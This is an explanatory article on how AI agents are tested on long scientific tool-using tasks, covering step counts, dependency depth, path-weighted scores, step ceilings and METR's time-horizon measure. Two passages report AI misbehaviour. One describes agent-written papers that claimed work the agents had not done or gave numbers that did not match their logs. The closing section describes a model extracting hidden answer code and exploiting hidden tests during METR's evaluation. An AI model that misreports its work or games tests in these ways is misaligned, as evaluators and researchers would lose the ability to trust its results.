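# Measuring AI agents on long scientific tasks: task length, sequential tool calls and end-to-end success

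## What is a long tool-using task in science, and how is an agent tested on one?

A long tool-using task in science is research that an AI system carries out through many successive requests to software, databases or laboratory instruments, where later requests depend on the results of earlier ones. Examples include estimating how tightly a drug candidate binds to a protein and tracing a disease signal in raw sequencing data to a gene. Unlike an exam, a test on such a task requires the system to do the work as well as know the answer, and an early mistake can spoil everything after it.

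An *agent* is a language model that acts by calling tools in a loop. The model writes a request, a program carries it out, the result goes back into the text the model reads, and the model writes the next request. One request and its result make up a *tool call*. The *harness* is the software around the model that supplies the prompt, the tools, any memory and the limits on time or spending. Every score measures the combination of a model and a harness. In *SciWorkBench* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 3.5 Flash had a mean score of 22 under one harness and 38 under the other on the same 98 research tasks.

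A *run* is one attempt at a task, from instruction to final answer. Its *trajectory* is the full record of messages, calls, results and files. An expert can usually write down a *reference path*, a sequence of calls that solves the task, but the agent may take a different one. *Milestones* are intermediate results that a tester can check separately. *End-to-end success* means that the final answer or final state passes the task's check, regardless of what happened along the way. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, by the AI company Anthropic, illustrates the difference between a final state and a final message with an agent that says it has booked a flight. The agent succeeds only if the reservation exists in the database.

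In *MolClaw*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave their agent three long drug-discovery tasks, which took from 8 to more than 50 tool calls in a row. In one, the agent had to simulate the changing shape of part of EGFR, a protein that many cancer drugs target, with two different simulation programs, and then rebuild the sampled shapes in full atomic detail. The agent ran into five tool failures. In one of them, it called a program by a slightly wrong name and got an empty result; it later listed all 74 tools on the server, found the right name and tried again. The run ended with 20 complete structures. Because the agent's builders chose this run for display, it illustrates what the work involves but is weak evidence of how often the agent succeeds.

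### Three acids, twelve calls

A smaller example, invented for illustration, is easier to follow. An agent must say which of three acids is strongest in water: chloroacetic, formic or acetic acid. For each acid it makes four calls:

1. It looks up the structure, which comes back as a short string of letters encoding the atoms and bonds.
2. It builds a three-dimensional geometry from that string.
3. It optimises the geometry, letting a program move the atoms until the energy stops falling.
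4. It computes the free energy that the acid needs to give up a proton. A lower value means a stronger acid.

The agent makes twelve calls for the three acids, then ranks the three numbers. Suppose the tools are perfect but the agent makes one mistake. The first lookup returns the correct string for chloroacetic acid, but the agent adds an extra letter C when copying it into the second call.

| Acid | Correct string | Free energy, correct run (kcal/mol) | Free energy, faulty run (kcal/mol) |
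|---|---|---|---|
| Chloroacetic | ClCC(=O)O | 3.9 | 5.4 |
| Formic | C(=O)O | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| Acetic | CC(=O)O | 6.5 | 6.5 |

The extra letter adds a carbon atom to the chain and turns the molecule into 3-chloropropanoic acid, a real and stable compound. The geometry therefore builds, the optimisation converges, the free energy is within the normal range for such acids, and no program returns an error. After twelve successful calls, the agent wrongly reports formic acid as the strongest.

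If the agent had dropped a bracket instead, the string would have been unreadable and the next program would have stopped with an error message. Chemistry software is much better at catching malformed input than valid input that describes the wrong molecule. In *Molecular LLM Agents*, a survey of the field, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn that converting a molecule from one representation to another can silently change its three-dimensional arrangement or the number of protons it carries, and that later steps then use the altered molecule.

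A question-answering test would not reveal that a model miscopies a string in its second tool call. If the task were simply to answer "Which is strongest: chloroacetic, formic or acetic acid?", the model could answer correctly from textbook knowledge without computing anything. Testing each skill separately would not help much either, because the model may write the string correctly every time when that is all it has to do. A better task would at least use acids whose strengths no textbook lists. Shen, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *SciAgentGym* that GPT-5 solved 41.3% of their tool-use tasks with tools and 32.3% without them, so a correct answer can be weak evidence that the agent did the work.

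An agent can also succeed end to end despite making an error along the way. Suppose a stray letter in the string for acetic acid makes the agent compute a value for propanoic acid instead. The two acids are about equally weak, so chloroacetic acid still ranks first and the run passes.

Real agents make this kind of mistake. Pham, Tanikanti and Keçeli (2025), in *ChemGraph*, built an agent at Argonne National Laboratory whose tools turn a molecule's name into a string, the string into a geometry, and the geometry into an optimised structure or a free energy. One molecule takes three calls, because a single call can both optimise the structure and calculate the free energy, and a whole reaction takes 9 to 12. On tasks of up to four calls, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku were right more than 87% of the time. On the two reaction tasks, GPT-4o-mini was right at most 20% of the time, and Claude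 3.5 Haiku was right 57% and 80% of the time.

Those models, now long out of date, made several kinds of error. GPT-4o-mini often left out a required setting when it requested a free energy, but the tool returned an error message, the model corrected the call, and it still reached 93% on that task. Other errors produced no message. Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes wrote a molecule's string from memory instead of calling the lookup tool, and the open model Qwen2.5-14B often made correct calls but then took the wrong values from the results.

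### The parts of a benchmark

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of running and scoring them. *GeneBench-Pro* (Li and Ho, 2026), for example, contains 129 problems in genomics and neighbouring fields, each packaged so that an agent can work on it alone.

The *task text* specifies what the agent must find out. In GeneBench-Pro, it gives brief context and defines the quantity to estimate, but leaves the method open. Prescribing the steps would mean testing only how well an agent follows instructions, while a vague text could let competent analysts reach different answers that are all correct. Anthropic's rule of thumb is that two experts working separately should agree on whether an answer passes. For the acids, the text has to specify that the solvent is water, because acidity depends on the solvent.

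The *data* are the files that the agent starts from. Li and Ho simulate all their data, including the flaws. Real data often allow several defensible analyses. With simulated data, the designers can ensure that only one analysis is defensible and check that tempting wrong ones give clearly different numbers. The drawback is that someone has to imagine the flaws that real data would have. Outside experts reviewed 82 of the 129 problems for realism, among other things.

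The *tools* may be a few purpose-built functions, as in the acid example, or a general programming environment with scientific libraries, as in GeneBench-Pro. They run inside a *sandbox*, an isolated computing environment where the agent can run programs and write files without affecting anything else, and which the tester can reset for the next run. The test's designer decides whether to allow internet access, which would let the agent search the literature as researchers do but could also let it look up the answer instead of doing the task.

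*Limits* cap the time, computing power, money or number of calls. They can decide the result, since an agent that runs out of time fails even if it was on the right track. The *grader* scores the result of a run. For the acids, a line of code that compares two names is enough. Grading by code is cheap and repeatable, but it can reject a valid answer in an unexpected form. A second language model can judge a written report against a list of criteria, but it needs calibration against human experts, who are slow and expensive. Anthropic advises keeping a reference solution that passes the grader, to show that the task is solvable and the grader works.

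Even when all the parts are in order, a task can be hard for the reason the acid example shows. Li and Ho build every problem around a chain of choices, where a plausible wrong choice changes the rest of the analysis. The best system they tested, GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, passed 31.5% of the problems in June 2026. Agents often noticed the warning sign in the data but didn't change the analysis. In the acid example, an agent would make the same mistake if it noted that its chloroacetic acid had eleven atoms instead of eight and carried on.

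### From question sets to workflows

Tests of this kind are recent. Earlier science benchmarks such as ScienceQA, SciBench and GPQA measured knowledge and reasoning through questions with known answers. Such questions were a reasonable test for models that could only produce text, but they are a poor match for research, which "rarely looks like a single fact-recall question", according to OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* (2026).

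The next agents used tools. ChemCrow, an early chemistry agent, connected GPT-4 to 18 tools for jobs such as planning a synthesis or predicting a property. Coscientist, from the same period, also worked with laboratory equipment. It read light-absorption spectra to identify samples and consulted hardware documentation to correct its own faulty instructions to an instrument. Zhang and colleagues, who built a later competitor, MolClaw, describe ChemCrow as limited to single-step tool calls, but Li and colleagues credit it with using tool results to change course. Both systems are now outdated, and newer models have overtaken the ones they used.

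As agents moved from single tool calls to workflows, benchmarks began to test workflows too. In 2025, ChemGraph's reaction tasks, which took 9 to 12 calls, were among its hardest. By August 2026, Li and colleagues could compare twelve benchmarks for molecular and scientific agents, covering simulation, reproduction of published results and the search for new materials. They caution against comparing scores across benchmarks, because a percentage may measure correct answers in one and completed programs in another.

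### What agents can do at the end of 2026

*Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins* (Arai, 2026) describes a laboratory in which several agents chose a research question about quantum spins in diamond, derived a theoretical result and ran experiments to test it. The first experiment agreed with the theory, but repeated reference measurements showed that the signal had drifted during data collection. The agents therefore treated the agreement as inconclusive and changed the measurement protocol, but kept the same acceptance criteria. The second experiment met those criteria. This is the reverse of the three-acid failure, because here the agents checked a plausible result before accepting it.

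In biology, OpenAI reported that an AI-proposed laboratory protocol raised the efficiency of a DNA-cloning procedure 79-fold, though human scientists set up and ran the experiments. Zitnik (2026) notes in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that laboratories have confirmed several findings by AI systems, but that evidence for the full loop, from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis, is still often anecdotal.

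*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a twelve-week experiment in which 936 agents, run by 35 laboratories, wrote 936 studies and linked 1.92 million reported numbers to the output files behind them. In the first laboratory, 20 of 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims. Most of the studies were about small language models, and anyone can check such results by running the code, which probably made honesty easier. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) reports that the research was rigorous but less original than human work, and that the agents still needed human guidance.

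Agents did much worse on a harder test, described in *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked scientists, nearly all of them from US national laboratories, for unpublished follow-ups to their own papers and for the conditions that a good follow-up would have to meet. Nine agents then attempted 15 of these problems each, with internet access, no time limit and, where the work needed it, a machine with eight high-end graphics processors. The resulting 135 papers took about 14 hours each. None met all the conditions, and 114 failed the integrity check, most often because the paper claimed work that the agent had not done or gave numbers that didn't match the agent's logs. GPT-6-Astra did best on integrity, passing on 11 of 15 problems. It also did the grading, so its lead over the others deserves some caution, but the finding that no paper met all the conditions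 does not depend on that lead.

These results are compatible. Arai shows that agents in one laboratory, using a system with built-in checks, can carry a study from question to confirmed result. Lee and colleagues measured how often agents do something comparable on problems that outsiders chose, and found that one recurring weakness was that agents checked their own work too leniently.

### Predicting success and explaining failure

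In *Benchmarking the Residual*, Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of benchmark. A *deployment* benchmark predicts how often the whole system will succeed, which a laboratory wants to know before handing work to an agent. It runs the complete system under realistic budgets and rules, and is only as good as its resemblance to real use. A *diagnostic* benchmark helps a developer find out why the system fails. It compares conditions that differ in a controlled way, which requires starting points that the tester can restore and replay. Peng and colleagues argue that neither kind replaces the other, and criticize the common practice of drawing diagnostic conclusions from results that can only support a prediction.

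Suppose a tester gives the agent a hundred different trios of acids and it ranks 60 of them correctly. A chemist using the same tools and harness on similar acids can expect about six right answers in ten. The tester can't tell from this score whether the other 40 went wrong at the strings, the geometries or the final ranking, so they run all hundred again with the correct strings supplied. If the score rises to 95, most of the failures came from wrong strings. The chemist should still expect about six in ten, because the agent will have to produce the strings itself.

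Into the Unknown is mainly predictive. Its result of zero is informative for anyone hoping to delegate a whole paper, but its authors had to read trajectories to suggest reasons for it. ChemGraph contains a simple diagnostic comparison. Pham and colleagues split the reaction tasks among a planner, an executor that made the tool calls, and an aggregator that saw only summaries of the results. With the same model, GPT-4o-mini, accuracy on reaction enthalpies rose from 17% to 77%. They attribute the earlier failures to the amount of text a single agent had to track. That may well be right, but the new design also broke the task into subtasks before any tool ran, and the comparison does not separate the effects of the two changes. A cleaner test would have kept the single agent and trimmed only the text it had to read.

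## How should the length of a task be counted in steps?

The number of tool calls in a ChemGraph or MolClaw run depends on how finely a developer divided the software into tools and how often the agent retried, so it is not a reliable measure of the task's length. A tester can count at least six different things, and the counts differ for the three-acid task.

| What the tester counts | Result for the three acids | When the tester knows it |
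|---|---|---|
| Fewest calls that suffice | 12 with the four tools, fewer if the model knows the strings | Rarely with certainty |
| Calls on the reference path | 12 | Before any run |
| Calls the agent made | 15, if it has to repeat three of them | After the run |
| Milestones | 3 if only the free energies count, 12 if every result does | Before any run |
| Dependency depth | 4 | Before any run |
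| Tokens | Depends on how much text the tools return | After the run |

The minimum number of calls needed to complete the task would be the natural measure, but it is hard to determine because it depends on what the agent remembers. An agent that remembers the three strings can skip the lookups and finish in nine calls, and an agent that remembers which acid is strongest needs none. Testers therefore count the calls in a reference path, which gives only an upper bound on the minimum.

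Tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes, are a poor measure of a task's length, although they track cost and the amount of text the model has to handle. *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (Zhang, Qomi and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 200 multiple-choice questions that each require a run of PHREEQC, a program that simulates chemical reactions in water. In one interface, the agent received an outline of the program's output and chose which sections to fetch. The other put up to 100,000 characters of output directly into the text the model reads. For the same questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 took in about 101,000 tokens per question with the outline and 258,000 with the full text, with nearly the same accuracy (84.0% and 83.5%).

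### Work and depth

The three-acid task takes twelve calls. Each acid requires four calls in a fixed order, but the calls for one acid don't use the results for another. *Dependency depth* is the number of steps on the longest chain in which each step needs the result of the one before, so this task has a depth of four.

An agent estimating how tightly a drug binds to a protein also makes twelve calls, but each call after the first needs the result of the one before. It fetches the protein's structure, fills in missing atoms, adds hydrogens, inserts the drug, surrounds everything with water, adds salt, relaxes the structure, heats it, settles the pressure, runs the simulation, discards the early part of the recording and computes the binding energy. The depth is therefore twelve.

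A mistake in the first call spoils three later calls in the acid task and eleven in the protein task. An agent that discovers the mistake at the end has to redo four calls in the acid task, but all twelve in the protein task. If the harness lets the model send several calls at once, the acid task takes four rounds, while the protein task still takes twelve. But if every call is equally likely to go wrong and the agent repairs nothing, both tasks have the same chance of finishing without a mistake, because each has twelve calls.

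Peng and colleagues recommend reporting *work exposure*, which they define as the number of required stages that a tester can check separately, alongside depth. In their software example, a hundred independent renames involve a lot of work but hardly any depth, whereas moving a database to a new format, along with the programs that store, serve and display its data, may involve only a few stages, each building on the last. Both numbers depend on how the tester divides the task into stages, so they mean little unless the benchmark also publishes those stages.

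### When one call does the work of ten

The number of calls also changes with the tools, even when the science stays the same. The acid task could come with any of these:

| Tools available | Calls | Depth, counted in calls |
|---|---|---|
| Four tools that take one acid at a time | 12 | 4 |
| Four tools that take a list of acids | 4 | 4 |
| One tool that goes from a name to a free energy | 3 | 1 |
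| A programming environment, where the agent writes one script | 1 | 1 |

The 1,780 tools that Shen and colleagues built for SciAgentGym include both single operations and composite tools that carry out a whole procedure, and the agent can also run its own Python code. In PHREEQC-MCQ-200, the five stronger agents took a median of seven or eight steps per question, but typically started the simulator only once. They used the other steps to write the input file, read the output and record the answer. One input file can describe a whole series of reactions, so the chemistry in a question can become much harder without requiring an extra call.

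Peng and colleagues make the same point about software, where one command can change hundreds of files and a hard-to-find bug can take many rounds without any visible progress. They propose defining a stage by a condition that its result must meet, regardless of how many calls it took. The acids would then have twelve stages whichever tools the agent has: a correct string, a valid geometry, a converged optimisation and a free energy for each molecule. The drawback is that a script may print only the final ranking, so a tester who wants to check the other results has to require the agent to save them.

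Call counts still carry some information that stage counts lack. With the four separate tools, the model has to copy each string into the next call and can add a stray letter. In a script, a variable carries the string from one line to the next, so this error cannot happen, although a mistake in the script can make the results for all three acids wrong. Composite tools therefore remove some opportunities to fail, and two benchmarks with identical chemistry can differ in difficulty because of their tools. Readers can see this only if each benchmark reports its stages, the calls on its reference path and its tools. Measuring a task by the time a human expert needs avoids dependence on the agent's tools, but has other problems.

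### Success by length of the reference path

SciAgentBench, the SciAgentGym test set, groups its tasks by number of steps. Shen and colleagues started from about 5,000 questions in existing science question sets and ended up with 259 tasks in physics, chemistry, materials science and the life sciences. Each task has a reference path checked by an expert. Most tasks have several sub-questions, and a run succeeds only if the agent answers all of them correctly.

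| Steps | Tasks | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Average of 19 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 | 54 | 58.8% | 57.4% | 47.4% |
| 4 to 7 | 126 | 38.4% | 36.5% | 28.0% |
| 8 or more | 79 | 34.6% | 20.3% | 16.4% |

GPT-5 did much worse on the middle group than on the shortest tasks. It scored another four points lower on the longest group, but with so few tasks, that drop could easily be luck. The results across models are stronger evidence of a decline, since 18 of the 19 did worse on the longest group than on the middle one. These models are old, so the percentages no longer show what agents can do, only how success varied with length at one moment. The tasks also differ in many ways besides length.

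Shen and colleagues tested the candidate questions on four leading models, including GPT-5, and removed those that the models answered correctly more than half the time on average. This lowers all the scores, so 41% overall does not mean that GPT-5 could solve 41% of the scientific problems a researcher might bring to it. The filter probably also narrows the gap between shorter and longer tasks, because a three-step question that was kept must be hard for some reason other than its length, while an eight-step question may have been kept simply because it has eight steps. Success might well fall more steeply with length in an unfiltered collection.

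Agents also didn't follow the reference paths. GPT-5 made an average of 3.41 tool calls per task, although 79% of the tasks are in the groups with four or more steps. Some steps may have needed no tool, since Shen and colleagues let an agent use a step for written reasoning instead of a call. GPT-5 may also have worked out without a tool what the expert did with software. Either way, the groups are based on the number of steps in the expert's solution and give little indication of how long GPT-5's own runs were.

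### Success weighted by path length

SciAgentBench also has a score for efficiency, *success weighted by path length*, which comes from research on robots that navigate through buildings. For each task it is

S × L / max(P, L)

where S is 1 if the run succeeds and 0 if it fails, L is the length of the reference path, and P is the length of the path the agent took. The benchmark's score is the average over all tasks. A successful run gets full marks if it is no longer than the reference, and proportionally less if it is longer. A failed run gets nothing.

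Here are four runs of the three-acid task, with a reference path of twelve calls:

| Run | Calls | Correct? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the reference path | 12 | Yes | 12/12 = 1 |
| Repeats four calls after error messages | 16 | Yes | 12/16 = 0.75 |
| Does everything in one script | 1 | Yes | 12/12 = 1 |
| Miscopies a string | 12 | No | 0 |

The success rate is 75%, and the weighted score is 2.75 divided by 4, or 0.69.

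For a robot, L is the length of the shortest route to the goal, which can be found from a map. In science, L is the length of a solution that one expert found acceptable. If the expert computed each free energy by a quick method and needed 12 calls, an agent that used a slower method and needed 24 gets half marks for an equally good answer. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that other valid routes exist and describe the score as a measure of agreement with the reference strategy. That description overstates what the score measures, because the formula compares only lengths, and an agent that reaches the right answer in 12 calls gets full marks even if its route is completely different.

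The score can also rank a careful agent below a less accurate one. Suppose one agent never checks its strings, uses twelve calls and is right 75% of the time, so it scores 0.75. A second agent spends one extra call per acid to confirm that the molecule has the right number of atoms, which would have caught the stray carbon. It uses fifteen calls and is right 90% of the time, so it scores 0.9 × 12/15 = 0.72 and ranks lower, though few chemists would prefer the first agent. The second agent would have to be right almost 94% of the time to match the first agent's score.

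Similarly, in the published results, the older model o3 has the highest weighted score, 0.26, against 0.24 for GPT-5, although o3 solved only 32.0% of the tasks, about nine percentage points less than GPT-5. A laboratory that pays for every simulation may care about the difference in efficiency, but it would learn more from the success rate and the number of calls reported side by side than from a product that shows neither.

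### Logical hops in ToolMATH

In *TOOLMATH*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried to measure something close to dependency depth. They turned worked solutions to mathematics problems into about 12,000 small tools, such as a function that lists the common divisors of two numbers, and paired 7,699 problems with the tools their solutions use. A language model then split each official solution into steps and went through them in order, adding each step to an existing group if it didn't need that group's results and otherwise starting a new group. The number of groups is the problem's number of *logical hops*.

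The rule is meant to avoid counting parallel steps twice, and it works for the three lookups in the acid task, which all go in the first group. Taken literally, however, it can also merge steps that have to happen in sequence. Optimising a geometry needs the geometry but not the string, so it could join the lookups. Calculating the free energy needs the optimised structure but not the original geometry, so it could join the geometry-building step. The acid task would then have two hops instead of four. The language model may have allowed for this indirect dependence, but the written rule doesn't ensure that it did.

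GPT-4o-mini, with exactly the tools it needed, solved 88% of the two-hop problems, 72% at five hops and 33% at seven. Without any tools, it solved 88%, 68% and 40%. Accuracy fell nearly as much without tool calls, so much of the decline must come from harder mathematics rather than a longer chain of calls. The results for the longest problems are also very uncertain. All the scores for eight or more hops are multiples of one seventh, which suggests that the group contains only seven problems.

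The decline disappears on ToolMATH's separate hard set of 329 problems, for which people wrote the tools by hand. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model that had to write a plan before it started, solved 60% of the three-hop problems, 54% at five hops, 77% at seven and 69% at eight or more. A likely reason is that each handwritten tool does more. There are only 362 tools for the 329 problems, so one call probably often covers several hops, as with the tool that takes an acid's name and directly returns its free energy.

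With stronger models, the hop count no longer indicates how many tool calls the agent makes. GPT-5 solved 99.2% of the problems in the main set but called a tool on only 3.9% of them. Claude 4.6 was about as accurate and called tools on 65.6%. Choi and colleagues also plotted accuracy against the number of calls made, and GPT-5's curve stays near the top but ends early. They caution that it ends early because GPT-5 avoids long chains of calls, so the curve does not show that it could complete one.

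### Counting the calls an agent made

When agents ignore the reference path, the obvious alternative is to count the steps they take, which depend on the model as well as the task. *The Tool Decathlon* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 17 models on the same 108 tasks. Its benchmark, Toolathlon, includes office work such as marking homework that arrives by email or chasing overdue customer tickets. The paper counts *turns*, each of which can include more than one tool call. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the most successful model at 38.6%, averaged 20.2 turns. Qwen-3-Coder averaged 28.5 turns and succeeded on 14.5% of the tasks, while Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 8.3 and succeeded on 3.7%. Because the tasks were identical, this more than threefold difference in length came from the models. In SciAgentBench, one small open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, made 16.55 calls per task, compared with 3.41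 for GPT-5, and solved far fewer tasks.

Toolathlon's own tables list turns taken but give no reference path for comparison. *PhGPO* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for training agents to choose tools, later paired Toolathlon tasks with reference paths and describes the benchmark's paths as ten to twenty steps long. That is somewhat shorter than most models' runs, but the paper kept only tasks with a verified successful path, which probably excluded some of the hardest. It also scored resemblance to the reference path separately from success, which avoided the main fault of the weighted score.

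To study the effect of length, Li and colleagues averaged the number of turns all the models took on each Toolathlon task and sorted the tasks into three equal groups by that average. Success was generally lower on tasks with higher averages, but the middle and longest groups did not clearly differ, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 did better on the longest group than on the middle one. Li and colleagues suspect that models often stop before they have looked at all the information they need. If so, a hard task that most models give up on would be counted as short, while an easy task that involves processing forty similar emails would be counted as long.

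The opposite distortion appears in PHREEQC-MCQ-200. Zhang and colleagues ran GPT-5.1 on all 200 questions three times and sorted the 600 runs by the number of steps the agent took:

| Steps taken | Runs | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 7 | 311 | 50.5% |
| 8 to 11 | 193 | 53.9% |
| 12 to 15 | 57 | 33.3% |
| 16 to 19 | 28 | 39.3% |
| 20 to 24 | 11 | 9.1% |

The share of correct answers does drop after eleven steps, although the last row is weak evidence because it has only eleven runs, one of them correct. The drop doesn't prove that agents lose their way after about eleven steps, because difficulty both lengthens runs and causes wrong answers. An agent that writes a good input file gets its result at once and answers. An agent that writes a bad one receives an error, edits the file, runs it again, reads the wrong part of the output and goes back. Zhang and colleagues attribute the longer runs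 to retries of this kind.

Stopping long runs early would probably not have helped, which suggests that length itself was not the problem. Of the 96 runs that went beyond eleven steps, 31 ended with the right answer, whereas blind guessing among four options would have given about 24. The extra steps did no visible harm and may have led to a few more right answers.

A fairer test would compare short and long runs of the same question, which removes differences between questions. This comparison is possible because GPT-5.1 answered 118 of the 200 questions correctly in some of its four runs and incorrectly in others. However, a bad input file at the start could make a run both longer and more likely to fail. To find out whether length itself causes failures, a tester has to set the length before the run begins, for example by adding stages of known difficulty.

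How strongly length goes with failure also depends on the agent's habits, as the failed runs in the same benchmark show:

| Agent | Median steps, all runs | Median steps, failed runs | Failed runs that reached the 24-step limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8 | 24 | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7 | 24 | 62% |
| GPT-5.4 | 8 | 10 | 4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| GPT-5.1 | 7 | 7 | 0% |

The two Claude models kept trying when something was wrong, so a long run was a strong sign of trouble. The older GPT models usually settled on a wrong answer after about as many steps as they needed for a right one. The Claude models were still more accurate, at over 83% compared with 54% for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. A plot of accuracy against run length would therefore show a collapse for the better agents and hardly any drop for the worse ones.

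### Step ceilings

The 24-step limit is a *step ceiling*, the point at which the harness ends the run even if the agent has not finished. Every benchmark needs a limit, because a stuck agent could otherwise keep spending money indefinitely, but a low limit distorts both the success rate and the recorded length.

Gemini 3 Flash is the extreme case. With the outline interface, it hit the step ceiling before answering 117 of the 200 questions, and scored 23.5%. With the full output, its median number of file reads fell from nine to two, it hit the ceiling on only 57 questions, and it scored 47.0%. Most of its failures came from hitting the ceiling. When it gave a readable answer, it was right more than 90% of the time with either interface. It would not necessarily have got 90% of all the questions right with unlimited steps, because the ones it finished were probably easier.

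The step limit also hides how long the runs would have been. Gemini's median with the outline was 24 steps, but more than half the runs stopped there, so the true median is at least 24. An average would be more misleading, since it would treat every interrupted run as if it had needed exactly 24 steps. A tester can avoid this by recording such runs as "24 or more", stating how many there were, and repeating some of them with a higher limit. Zhang and colleagues expect that a higher limit could turn some of the Claude models' failures into successes, at considerable cost, but would do little for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which had usually answered before reaching the limit.

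Different limits on turns and time can also distort a comparison between harnesses. On a sample of 50 questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 80% right in the researchers' own harness with the outline interface. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the same model got 60% right with a limit of 20 turns and ten minutes. Half of its 20 errors there were runs that hit one of these limits without giving an answer. The harnesses also differed in other ways, but a reader who saw only the two percentages would not suspect that the limits had affected the result.

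A fixed ceiling on steps also causes a problem in any study of task length, because it leaves less room for error on longer tasks. Under a ceiling of 24 steps, an agent can repeat every step of an eight-step task twice but cannot repeat any step of a 24-step task. Success will then fall with length even if the agent is just as good at every step. SciAgentBench allows 50 rounds with one call in each, which is generous for a reference path of eight steps. The longest MolClaw run, at more than 50 calls, would have failed under that limit no matter how well the agent worked. Setting the ceiling at a fixed multiple of the reference path, say three times its length, gives short and long tasks the same proportion of spare steps.

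## Can task length be measured by the time a human expert needs?

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, measures task length by the time a human expert needs, which does not depend on the agent's tools. Its best-known measure of what agents can do, the *time horizon*, is the task length at which an agent succeeds with a stated probability, usually 50%. METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so scientists who want to use the measure need to know how METR arrives at it and which steps would still work in a laboratory.

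Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks in the same environment as the agents, and earned bonuses for succeeding and for beating the others' times. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. If one expert takes one hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours (the square root of 1 × 4), while the ordinary average is two and a half. For 21 tasks without a usable timing, the researchers estimated the time themselves.

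Each agent then attempted each task about eight times, and a program marked every run as a success or a failure. Some tasks produce a continuous score, such as the speed of a program, and there the agent had to reach a threshold set by human performance. The last step fits a curve to each agent's results:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−b × log₂(h / t)))

Here t is the human time for a task and p is the agent's predicted chance of success. The fit finds the values of h and b that best match the runs. When t equals h, the logarithm is zero and p is 50%, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Because the formula uses the logarithm of time, increasing t from one hour to two changes the odds of success by the same factor as increasing it from eight hours to sixteen.

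Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of four hours and a slope of 0.6 per doubling:

| Human time | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 86% |
| 1 hour | 77% |
| 2 hours | 65% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 35% |
| 16 hours | 23% |

At the 80% horizon, success is four times as likely as failure. The natural logarithm of four is 1.39, and dividing it by the slope of 0.6 gives 2.31 halvings, which reduce four hours to about 48 minutes. This slope is realistic, since Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were roughly one-fifth as long as 50% horizons. The same curve puts the 99% horizon at a little over one minute. METR does not report 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

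METR's page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a four-hour horizon refers to the time human experts need, not the time the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Success also varies among tasks near the horizon, rather than being an even chance on each. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5, with a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR also does not count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because many people could do them in parallel. By that rule, ranking three hundred acids does not count as a longer task than ranking three.

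### From one hour to a working week

In early 2025, the best model that Kwa and colleagues tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. The longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

METR then revised the tasks in Time Horizon 1.1, increasing the total from 170 to 228 and the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. This changed the horizons of the same models. GPT-5's rose from 138 to 214 minutes, and that of an early version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. METR attributes the changes mainly to the new tasks and to chance, and less to new testing software. A horizon therefore depends on the set of tasks as well as the agent, which makes horizons from different sets hard to compare.

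METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks and used estimates for the rest. This became a problem as models improved. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the number literally. In May 2026, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with these tasks.

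METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), appeared in November. It adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If the horizon had doubled every seven months, it would have grown from 59 minutes in early 2025 to only about seven hours by autumn 2026.

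METR also tested judgement in the update. Models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score, and in a separate task the models scored philosophical arguments. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring the arguments. Results like these are hard to express as a time horizon. If an agent fails at tasks of every length, its success rate never reaches 50%, so it has no horizon. The same problem would arise with the 135 research papers that Lee and colleagues collected from agents, because none of the papers met all the conditions.

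### When the agent cheats

An agent can cheat to pass a task that it could not otherwise complete. METR (2026) defines cheating as raising a score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using strategies that the task disallows. METR began testing OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the Time Horizon 1.1 tasks before the model's release. In June 2026, it reported that it had detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. Its intermediate submissions also included exploits that revealed information about a task's hidden tests.

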